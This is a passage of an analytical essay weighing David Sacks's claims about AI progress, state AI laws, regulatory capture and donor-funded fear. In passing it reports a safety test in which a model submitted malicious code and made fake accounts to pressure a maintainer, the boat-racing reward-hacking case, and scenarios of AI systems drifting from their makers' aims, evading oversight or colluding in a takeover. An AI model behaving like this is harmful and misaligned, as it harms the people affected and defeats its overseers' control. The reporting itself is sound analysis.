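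They were also less sure of 2027 than the title suggests. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their mode, the single most likely year for AGI, and that their medians were somewhat later. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The medians were later because AGI could easily take decades longer than expected but could not arrive before the forecast was written. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalled that the timeline had been close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but that Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time they published. In May 2025, three months before Sacks's post, Kokotajlo was guessing 2028.

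A second detailed forecast, *Situational Awareness*, an essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, came out in June 2024. He expected models that could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, then an "intelligence explosion" between 2027 and 2029, and a decisive advantage from superintelligence in the 2030s. In mid-2026, according to *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, the first prediction still had 18 months left and the others were pending. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within about five years, so these forecasts would not come due until around 2030.

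Sacks was right about the size of the gap, though. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project conceded in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) that the race was closer than its scenario had predicted, with the top American companies only zero to two months apart. A lead of one month gives a company much less room than a lead of nine, so the mistake matters to the scenario.

### How much clustering can show

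Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how far an observation should change someone's mind. One multiplies how likely each possibility seemed beforehand by how likely the observation would be if that possibility were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. An observation strongly favors one possibility over another only if it was much more likely under the first.

Suppose, for illustration, that clustering has a 90 percent chance of occurring if AI risk is low, since competitors in a normal industry often end up close together. The chance is 10 percent if a single-leader takeoff is already under way, and 80 percent if the danger comes from misuse or from many developers at once, because neither requires one company to be far ahead. Someone who starts out 60 percent confident that risk is low, and splits the rest evenly between the other two possibilities, would become 75 percent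 confident after observing clustering. They would then give a single-leader takeoff about 3 percent and danger from misuse or many developers about 22 percent.

| Possibility | Before | Probability of clustering | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is low | 60% | 0.9 | 0.54 | 75% |
| Single-leader takeoff under way | 20% | 0.1 | 0.02 | 3% |
| Danger from misuse or many developers | 20% | 0.8 | 0.16 | 22% |

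Clustering is nine times as likely if risk is low as it is in a single-leader takeoff (0.9 versus 0.1), so the probability of such a takeoff falls to nearly zero. But clustering is only about 1.1 times as likely if risk is low as it is if the danger comes from misuse or many developers (0.9 versus 0.8), so it provides almost no evidence against that danger. In this example, the probability of that danger even rises slightly, from 20 to 22 percent, because a single-leader takeoff has become much less likely.

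Someone who thinks that several strong companies would restrain each other's systems might replace 0.8 with a much lower number, or might say that clustering makes the danger smaller as well as less likely. But to get a ratio near 9 to 1, they would have to believe that misuse hardly ever happens in a competitive market, which is difficult to defend.

The table refers to a takeoff already "under way", but *AI 2027* describes one that begins in 2027, so a fairly close race in 2025 was quite likely under its scenario. Because the scenario predicted a bigger gap than there was, a fair estimate of the probability of clustering under it might be 0.6. Clustering would then favor low risk over the scenario by 1.5 to 1. If low risk was the only alternative, a person who had been 20 percent confident in the scenario should still be about 14 percent confident.

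Several modest pieces of evidence can add up when they are independent, but Sacks's observations overlap. Similar test scores and frequent changes of leader are almost the same fact, because companies that are close together will naturally overtake one another. Specialization overlaps with both, since a company that leads in coding and trails in math will look about equal to its rivals on average. Counting these as three separate pieces of evidence would greatly overstate the case.

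### Danger without a single leader

The risk of misuse may be higher with many competing developers than with a single leader. An attacker needs help from only one model, so the developer with the weakest safeguards matters most. If each of five companies had a 10 percent chance of a serious safeguard failure in a given year, and the failures were independent, the chance of at least one would be 41 percent. Competition would reduce this risk only if it made each company more careful, but companies racing to release the next model have some reason to test it less.

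Sacks expected downloadable models to offer 80 to 90 percent of the capability of the best models at 10 to 20 percent of the cost. That is good for most customers. It also means that dangerous abilities in the best models will probably reach downloadable ones before long, and users can remove the downloadable models' safeguards. The delay gives defenders some time to prepare, but Sacks did not discuss how they should use it.

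Several people who took rapid takeoff seriously expected misuse to cause trouble first. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, predicted in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that AI-enabled hacking would scare people before AI-enabled bioterrorism did. He based this partly on how quickly models were already improving at coding. Hacking with AI does not require a rapid takeoff, and by the spring of 2026 a model's hacking skill had alarmed the White House.

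Loss of control with several developers is a harder case, and Srinivasan's balance of power is a serious argument here. If one system began to act against people, others of similar ability could help detect and contain it. No system would be so far ahead that its first mistake would be fatal to everyone. Sacks's mention of Oppenheimer suggests a comparison with nuclear weapons. Five countries had tested them by 1964, and many historians think the balance between those countries helped prevent a third world war.

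Nuclear deterrence worked, as far as it did, because each government controlled its own bombs. Srinivasan assumed something similar when he wrote of "human/AI fusions", in which each AI serves the people it works with. People worried about loss of control doubt that assumption. Developers use similar methods and data, so their systems might share the same flaw, which would make one system a poor check on another. In the bleaker ending of *AI 2027*, the leading American and Chinese systems have both drifted from their makers' intentions, and they strike a deal at humanity's expense. The scenario is fictional, and nobody knows how likely such a deal would be, but it describes a catastrophe that happens despite the presence of a second strong developer.

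### Specialists, prompts and objectives

It is doubtful that models were specializing much even in August 2025. Companies gave their chatbots different personalities, and some chatbots were better at coding than others, but all the leading models could write essays, solve math problems and program. Specialization in coding should not have reassured Sacks anyway. The forecasters cared most about coding, because AI that writes good software can speed up AI research. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's models improve at many things, and the company deliberately makes them best at helping to build their successors.

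His point about prompting and checking was accurate at the time. The same week it discussed GPT-5, Transformer described research by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, on code written by agents from early 2025. The code often worked but needed further repairs before anyone could use it. Another METR experiment, a randomized trial with experienced open-source programmers, had found that AI tools slowed them down.

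Sacks used this premise mainly to argue that AI would not cause mass unemployment, and it was reasonable evidence for that. It is less useful as evidence about catastrophe, because a need for checking protects people only if they do the checking, and they have an incentive to stop once a system is usually right. The Action Plan, which Sacks had just signed, urged the Defense Department to hand automated tasks over to AI permanently. Checking also gets harder as the work gets more difficult. In *AI 2027*, people need several days to double-check what the model does in one day.

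The claim that models were "at zero" in setting their own objectives is true in the sense that companies choose what to reward in training and users choose the tasks. But people could still lose control of a model that did not choose its own objectives, because training can produce goals that nobody chose. A system can also pursue a goal effectively without having chosen it, as chess programs do when they beat human players.

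A system given a goal also has to set smaller goals to reach it, and models now do this much more actively. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, though the institute reported no resulting harm.

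### The record to December 2026

Sacks's observation that companies keep overtaking one another has held up very well. Fifteen months after his post, no company had pulled far ahead of the others. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on an index that combines many tests, put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on 28 October 2026, when only selected users could try it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place after its release on 9 November, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third.

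METR measures the pace of AI progress by a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Transformer pointed out that GPT-5, which had disappointed the public, fell exactly on METR's exponential trend. METR noted in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that horizons had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. That rate multiplies the horizon by ten in a year, compared with a little over three at the earlier rate.

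The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so they don't give a reliable growth rate. METR's long tasks are also difficult to calibrate. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length, so the figure doesn't mean that a company can leave it unsupervised for three working days.

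Even professional forecasters underestimated how fast AI was improving. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster recounted her prediction, made early in 2026, that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. The leading model at the time managed about five hours. A month later, METR estimated that its successor, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after it, could manage about 12 hours. She did not take that estimate literally, but it was already half of her year-end forecast.

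A takeoff requires AI to speed up its own improvement, so a longer horizon alone is not a takeoff. The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own improvement comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, reviewed internal data on its models, computing power and workforce, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the METR staff would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

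*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) noted that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the current acceleration in AI progress. A company can speed up by buying more chips, which would not show that AI was improving AI. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

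The estimate has weaknesses. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer, which could mean Anthropic's older scores understated its models' abilities, or that its models are less tuned to tests than other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, because it said the evidence could help competitors. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust, although METR was free to publish its main conclusions and took no payment for the work.

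If AI helps every leading company at about the same time, they can all accelerate and still overtake one another. Sacks assumed that overtaking "shouldn't be possible" during a takeoff, but that is true only if one company gets the benefit long before the others. By late 2026, an acceleration shared among several developers looked more likely than the runaway leader he had described.

The forecast dates moved both later and earlier. For several months after Sacks's post, events seemed to support him. AI Futures Project calculated that progress in 2025 had been about 65 percent as fast as *AI 2027* predicted. By the middle of the year, the best model had scored 74.5 percent on a test of fixing software bugs, compared with 85 percent in the scenario, and AI was speeding up research less than the group had expected. OpenAI's revenue, however, was slightly ahead of the forecast. Allowing for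 slower growth in computing power and staff, the group now placed the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, had already claimed vindication in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He wrote that AGI "ain't actually coming in 2027" and that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that it would probably not arrive this decade. It was fair to point out that the forecasters had pushed back their dates, but they did so openly and were soon moving them earlier again.

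In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI coding had progressed faster than they expected. Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for when an AI company would rather lay off its human programmers than give up its AI ones from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly further in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

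METR's findings about Anthropic then abruptly changed the forecasters' minds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI had sped up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, about five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months before, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of such a large speed-up by then below 4 percent. All of them now expected that, unless companies deliberately slowed down, AI would become good enough in 2027 that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without it. They put the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

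A surprise that large could mean the world has changed or the model was poor from the start. Lifland and colleagues admitted they had written quickly and could not yet explain why their model had missed the speed-up. They also relied heavily on METR's report, so if METR is wrong about Anthropic, much of their update is unfounded.

Other observers reached similar conclusions, partly from the same evidence. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic study, thought the company had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) added that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year. Christiano, who argued in 2018 that takeoff would be gradual, now thought an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months and called for a pause, according to Mowshowitz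 (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Mowshowitz also covered the many skeptics in a section of his survey.

The skeptics can point to what models still do badly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new ways of evaluating AI, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Companies can train a model on millions of coding problems because a computer can check the answers, but it may take a year to find out whether a new research direction was a good idea. Sayash Kapoor, one of the critics who had contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

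If AI cannot learn this kind of judgment, human researchers will remain a bottleneck however fast the code gets written, and Sacks's point that people have to guide and verify the work will have been important. Lifland and his colleagues predict that AI will learn it, and that the leading companies will no longer need their human researchers by the start of 2028. If the companies still need them then, a White House adviser could correctly say that a prediction of takeoff had failed.

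## The claim that AI companies warn of danger to gain from regulation

In August 2025 Sacks argued that the doomers had made bad predictions. Two months later he said that one AI company still warned of danger because it stood to gain from the rules that fear would produce. Economists call it regulatory capture when firms use regulation to serve themselves, for example by burdening smaller rivals.

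### Vance's question and Sacks's charge

Vance had already made a general version of the argument in Paris. He said the people "most aggressively demanding" regulation were "very often the people who already have an incumbent advantage in the market", according to Roll Call's transcript. He argued that governments should ask who would benefit when a "massive incumbent" requests a safety rule. He promised that American law would keep "big tech, little tech and all other developers on a level playing field". He didn't name a company or a rule, and because he said only "very often", his claim doesn't exclude the possibility that an incumbent would ask for a good rule.

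On 14 October 2025, Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He added that it was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". This second statement makes claims about who caused the state laws and how those laws affect start-ups, and people can check both without knowing anyone's motives.

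He was responding to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, who had just published a speech he gave at a conference in Berkeley. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) recalled that as a child he saw frightening shapes in his dark bedroom, then turned on the light and found a pile of clothes on a chair. Clark said that with AI, people turn on the light and find "true creatures".

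Clark said he was "deeply afraid" and gave several reasons. Anthropic's newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed more signs of situational awareness: it sometimes acted as though it knew it was an AI system. He also described an experiment that he and Amodei had written about in 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. A system they had trained to play a boat-racing game never finished the race. It drove in circles to hit the same high-scoring barrel, crashing and catching fire each time, because that earned more points. Clark thought language models had the same basic problem. AI had also begun to write parts of the software used to build its successors, so he could not rule out that a later system would want a say in its own design.

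The talk of creatures is overheated, but most of what Clark asked for was mild. He wanted the public to force companies to publish data about jobs, mental health and misaligned systems. He did help Sacks's case by predicting that there would "surely be some crisis" and saying that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". A hostile reader could take this as a plan to pass laws while people are frightened, though anyone who plans for emergencies would say something similar. Clark also questioned his opponents' motives, saying that some people were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to persuade the public that AI was just a tool.

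### Anthropic's reply

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Within a week, Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a former colleague of Sacks at PayPal, had publicly defended the company, Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

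Amodei answered at greater length on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He said he strongly agreed with Vance's recent remark that AI would probably both help and hurt people. He also listed Anthropic's work for the government, including a $200 million agreement with the military. Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California bill, because Congress was slow to pass the single federal standard he preferred.

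He answered the charge about start-ups by pointing out that the California bill exempted any company with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that damaging start-ups would make "no sense" because they were among Anthropic's most important customers, with tens of thousands of them using its models.

### Stigler's theory

The theory behind the charge is usually traced to George Stigler, a University of Chicago economist who later won a Nobel Prize. In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) challenged the view that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit.

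Existing firms in a politically influential industry would usually gain more from having the government keep newcomers out than from a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms, which then share it. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airline route network since its creation in 1938, and that federal deposit insurers had cut the entry of new banks by 60 percent.

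His best example for the AI debate is about trucks. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a load of 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroads, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. Protecting the roads, the apparent reason for a weight limit, doesn't explain the difference, because a heavy truck does the same damage whether or not it competes with a train.

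Later economists added an argument about fixed costs, which Steven Salop and David Scheffman called "raising rivals' costs" in 1983. Suppose a rule costs every company $2 million a year. A company with revenue of $7 billion pays 0.03 percent of its revenue, while a company with revenue of $10 million pays 20 percent and may have to close. The large company profits from the rule if the customers it gains are worth more than $2 million a year to it. Under this theory, large firms will favor rules with high fixed costs and be much less inclined to favor rules that exempt small firms.

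Stigler's ideas also weaken Amodei's point about customers. Stigler wrote that butter producers want the government to suppress margarine and encourage bread. Start-ups that buy Claude and build products on it increase demand for Anthropic's models, as bread does for butter, while start-ups that train their own competing models are substitutes, like margarine. Anthropic could therefore want more of the first kind of start-up and fewer of the second.

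The theory has limits, some of which Stigler described himself. Small firms have votes and sympathetic politicians, so they often get special treatment. When the government rationed imported oil in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they used each day, and the largest received only 3.8 percent. An article in ProMarket (2021), published by the Chicago research center named after Stigler, says that his theory also does not easily explain how regulation begins, because industries often oppose new rules.

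### The strongest case against Anthropic

AI safety rules could fit the theory well. Testing whether a model can help someone make a virus takes the same specialists whether the developer has ten customers or ten million. Anthropic already employs such people. In its letter supporting SB 53, which appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the company wrote that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". Such a law would cost Anthropic very little, while rivals that don't yet follow these practices would have to pay to adopt them.

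The same letter warned that without a law, developers might cut back on safety to compete. That is the usual public-interest argument for regulation, but a company would also make it if it wanted its competitors to bear the same costs it did.

Safety is also part of Anthropic's brand, and warning customers that AI is dangerously powerful also promotes it as powerful. Rules also tend to spread to more companies. The California legislature declared in SB 53 that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". A future rule could put developers who let anyone download their models out of business, since they can't monitor the users or take a model back. Those models are often the cheapest competition for companies that sell access to their own.

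A person could believe all of this and still think Amodei is sincere, since people find it easy to believe things that would benefit them.

In August 2026, after leaving his White House post, Sacks again accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules that only it could easily follow, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (Kahn, 2026). The investor Gavin Baker had said on Sacks's podcast that, according to people he trusted, Amodei thought Anthropic might someday be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks called the supposed ambition "hubristic" and wrote that Amodei considered AI "too powerful to distribute", whereas Sacks considered it "too powerful to centralize". He warned that a regulator would become "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans wait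 in line for a driver's license, and that models would queue for approval while China raced ahead.

Amodei replied that Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but said this was because of the cost of computing and would happen without any regulation.

### What a start-up would owe

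Two state laws were central to this dispute. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, two weeks before Sacks's post. New York's RAISE Act passed the legislature in June and became law in December.

SB 53 has two thresholds, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It applies only to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in Biden's order. A developer that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates, is a "large frontier developer" and has many more duties. New York first used computing power to decide which developers were large, but in 2026 it switched to California's revenue test and cut its maximum fines by 90 percent, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The resulting duties, with New York's taken from New York State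 Senate's *S. 8828*, are roughly these:

| Company | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up that builds an app on another company's model | Nothing | Nothing |
| Start-up that trains its own model below 10^26 operations | Nothing | Nothing |
| Start-up above 10^26 operations, with revenue up to $500 million | Short notice about each new model; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Short notice about each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
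| Developer above 10^26 operations, with revenue over $500 million | All of the above, plus a public safety plan and summaries of risk tests; fines up to $1 million per violation | All of the above, plus a public safety plan, summaries of risk tests, registration and a share of the regulator's costs; fines up to $1 million, then $3 million |

The first row covers most AI start-ups. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's guide, confirms that New York's rules do not apply to companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models.

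To reach the third row, a start-up would have to spend about $140 million on computing for a single training run, at the 2024 prices used earlier for Biden's threshold. It would then have to publish seven facts: the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the types of media it handles (such as text or images), its intended uses, and any restrictions on those uses. Most companies already put these on a product page, and an employee could write them in a day. The start-up must also report serious incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. The fines in both laws apply only to large developers, though a California employee could sue a smaller one for retaliation.

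Sacks was wrong about these two laws, which require nothing of nearly all start-ups and very little of the rest. Some other state laws do affect small companies. Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination is one, but it is unrelated to the dangers Clark described.

Fixed costs matter more for developers just above the revenue threshold. If the full set of duties cost $5 million a year, a guess, a developer with revenue of $501 million would pay about 1 percent of its revenue. Anthropic would pay less than 0.01 percent, since its sales were running at $65 billion a year by August 2026, according to Kahn's newsletter. That difference would give Anthropic a real advantage over a mid-sized rival, although a 1 percent cost is unlikely to put any developer out of business.

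The exemption makes SB 53 less protective. In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, criticized the bill for leaving out small developers. They noted that small companies can build risky models too, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. The experts Newsom appointed to study the question also advised against thresholds based on company size. It is hard to satisfy both these critics and Sacks, because a law that covered every dangerous model would put more of its costs on small firms.

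Sacks's comparison to the DMV doesn't fit these laws, because neither state makes a developer wait for approval. New York comes closest, since a large developer must file a disclosure statement to operate there, but the statement contains names, addresses and owners. If Congress created an agency that had to approve each model, the danger of capture would be much greater, because companies could try to control entry to the market, as the airlines and banks in Stigler's work had. Because a start-up with 18 months of cash can't spend 12 months waiting for approval, long delays could also keep new companies out of the market.

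A rule can favor large companies and still be worth having. Kahn observed that restaurant chains probably cope with food safety rules more easily than family restaurants. But San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, and few customers would want to abolish the inspections.

### Who lobbied for and against the laws

The largest companies mostly opposed SB 53, at least through their trade groups. They should have supported it if safety laws like it mainly protected them. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. The Chamber of Progress, another technology industry group, opposed it outright.

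Anthropic was the only leading AI developer among more than 50 registered supporters of SB 53. The others included labor unions, children's groups, the University of California and a few small AI companies. Three advocacy groups had sponsored the bill, and the state senate had passed an earlier version 37 to 0. This makes it very unlikely that Anthropic was "principally responsible" even for this bill, let alone for the more than 100 AI laws that states had passed. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* also found little evidence for that part of the charge.

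The opponents had more success in shaping the bill. To address their concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lawmakers dropped the independent audits that would have been required from 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Regulated companies also influence the regulator when they get a rule weakened, but Vance and Sacks did not complain about that. After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI said it was "pleased" and Meta called the law a step in the right direction.

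This evidence doesn't rule out one version of the capture argument, in which a costly rule benefits whichever company can comply most cheaply. That company may be Anthropic rather than Google. But the rivals hurt by the rule would then be Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, which have the means to defend their own interests. The label "massive incumbent" also fit Anthropic poorly in October 2025, when the company was four years old and its annual sales of about $7 billion were roughly 2 percent of Google's.

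Anthropic's record on an earlier California bill also counts somewhat against the charge. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly audits and the ability to shut a model down, with fines of up to 10 percent of the computing cost of training for a first offense and 30 percent for later ones. A company that wanted to burden its rivals with compliance work would have had reason to support the bill as written. Anthropic asked lawmakers to narrow it, and after they made changes, said only that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. In 2025 it still objected to the bill's "prescriptive technical mandates".

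Michigan Public reported that OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz spent months lobbying for the federal government to override state AI laws. Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, called a patchwork of 50 state laws a "startup killer". He may be right, but Vance's question also applies to this lobbying, since Google is a massive incumbent and was asking for a change in the law.

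Companies on both sides of the debate over AI regulation were paying to influence the law, though the records of how much they spent are incomplete. Anthropic spent $910,000 on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, nearly three times as much as in the previous quarter. OpenAI had spent more in all of 2024 than Anthropic had by that point in 2025. According to Gizmodo, technology firms had also put more than $100 million into new super PACs, political committees with no spending limit, to promote AI before the 2026 elections. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, were behind the largest of them. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favor AI safeguards. These figures cannot be added together because lobbying reports and campaign donations measure different things.

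If Anthropic was trying to capture the federal government, it had little success. In 2026 it refused to allow the Pentagon "all lawful use" of its models, and the administration responded by trying to label the company a "supply chain risk", as Platformer reported.

### Whether the warnings are true

If Sacks was right that Anthropic warns of catastrophe to make money, its warnings deserve less weight, because it would issue many of them even if there were no danger.

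To illustrate the discount with invented numbers, suppose a company with something to gain would issue a warning 90 percent of the time if the danger were real and 60 percent of the time if it were not. Its warning would be weak evidence, because it would be only 1.5 times as likely if the danger were real. For a scientist with nothing to gain, the figures might be 60 and 10 percent, so the same warning would be six times as likely if the danger were real, making it four times as strong as the company's. But even the company's warning is not evidence of safety, and Sacks would have needed evidence about AI itself to show that it is safe.

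A company's possible gain from regulation is a reason to be skeptical of claims that people must take on trust. Clark's talk of creatures coming to life deserves a lot of skepticism, but the racing boat example deserves very little, because other researchers can train a system on a game and see what it does, and they have found many similar cases.

When OpenAI ran the boat experiment in 2016, it was a nonprofit with almost nothing to sell, and Anthropic would not exist for another five years. Clark and Amodei were already writing about systems that pursue the wrong goal, so their worry can't have come from a wish to protect Anthropic's sales. Some warnings are older than the AI industry. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in 1960 about machines that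 pursue a goal their makers specified badly.

Many scientists who do not work for AI companies have said much the same more recently. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has warned about loss of control for over a decade. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, works at a university and a nonprofit. The experts Newsom appointed, led by people from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote in June 2025 that sufficiently capable systems "may develop deceptive behaviors" and get around oversight mechanisms.

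Complete independence is hard to find, though. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the three leaders of Newsom's group, later agreed to join Anthropic as its chief global affairs officer. Some researchers outside the companies rely on donors who worry about AI, which Sacks treated as a separate scandal. Scientists can also be wrong when no money is involved. Still, the capture argument explains at most why a few companies warn of danger, and it does not explain why Turing or Russell did.

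The statements of the trade groups that opposed SB 53 are useful evidence because these groups had the opposite interest. They wrote of "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models". The phrase suited their argument about which developers the law should cover, but if they had thought catastrophic risk was a fiction, they could have told the legislature so.

Baker's complaint in August 2026 is also hard to reconcile with the idea that fear is good for business. He blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI and increasing opposition to new data centers, which Anthropic needs as much as anyone. Amodei doubted that warnings were the main cause and described the problem as a "crisis of trust". He thought the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they had promised.

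### Sacks's own investments

Sacks had financial interests as well. When he accused Anthropic, he was advising the president on AI while he and his venture capital firm, Craft Ventures, held stakes in technology companies with ties to AI. NPR later counted 400 or more such stakes. He had sold some larger holdings, including Amazon, Meta and xAI. In July 2025, Craft led or joined a $22 million investment in Vultron, a start-up that makes AI tools for federal contractors. Gizmodo reported that the announcement mentioned that the White House's AI adviser had co-founded Craft.

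Federal law makes it a crime for officials to work on matters that affect their own finances. The government can waive the rule if it judges that the financial interest is unlikely to affect the official's work, and Sacks received such waivers. Kathleen Clark, the ethics specialist who called them a "sham", told NPR that they lacked a rigorous, objective analysis and were "like a presidential pardon in advance". Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether he had worked more than the 130 days a year his status allowed.

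Sacks said that he had lost money on the stakes he sold and that the Office of Government Ethics had found no conflict in his firm's investments. He accused the New York Times, which had investigated his holdings, of ignoring facts that did not suit its story, and hired a defamation law firm to write to the paper. The Times stood by its reporting. If he did lose money overall, that is some evidence that he did not take the job to get rich, though the holdings he kept could still benefit from his policies.

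As an investor in start-ups, Sacks has an obvious reason to dislike state AI laws, so people should discount his word that the laws were damaging start-ups, just as they should discount Anthropic's word that its models are frightening. But anyone can check his claim against the thresholds in the text of the laws.

Bannon, who opposed Sacks within Trump's coalition, told NPR that his "bigger problem" was Sacks's judgment, not his conflicts of interest. He asked what anyone in the administration was doing to reduce the risk.

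## The claim that donors manufactured public fear of AI

Most Americans who distrust AI have no business interest in regulating it, so regulatory capture cannot explain their distrust. Sacks offered another explanation in early November 2025, when he wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of groups funded by a few billionaires, had created it. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) put the funding he was complaining about at $1 billion.

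### The network Sacks described

Sacks had given a longer version in late May on the All-In Podcast, which he co-hosts, in an episode titled *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside*. He focused on effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. Some of its donors fund work on AI risk. The largest is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who gives through Open Philanthropy, a foundation renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Sacks called the groups the foundation supports an "elaborate network of front organizations" and connected them to Anthropic and to Biden's AI staff.

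Some of those connections are real. Holden Karnofsky, who helped build Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei, Dario Amodei's sister. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on AI in Biden's White House, and Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute, both joined Anthropic. Karnofsky had left Open Philanthropy in 2024 and was working at Anthropic when Sacks spoke as if he still handed out the foundation's money, so the overlap was, if anything, closer than Sacks said.

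Sacks said the network wanted "global AI governance", meaning national and then international control of computing power, and that Biden's 2023 order served that goal. He said the order also "led to woke AI", citing Google's image generator, which in early 2024 drew George Washington as a Black man. When Barack Obama shared news articles about AI and jobs around the time of the episode, Sacks called it part of an "influence operation".

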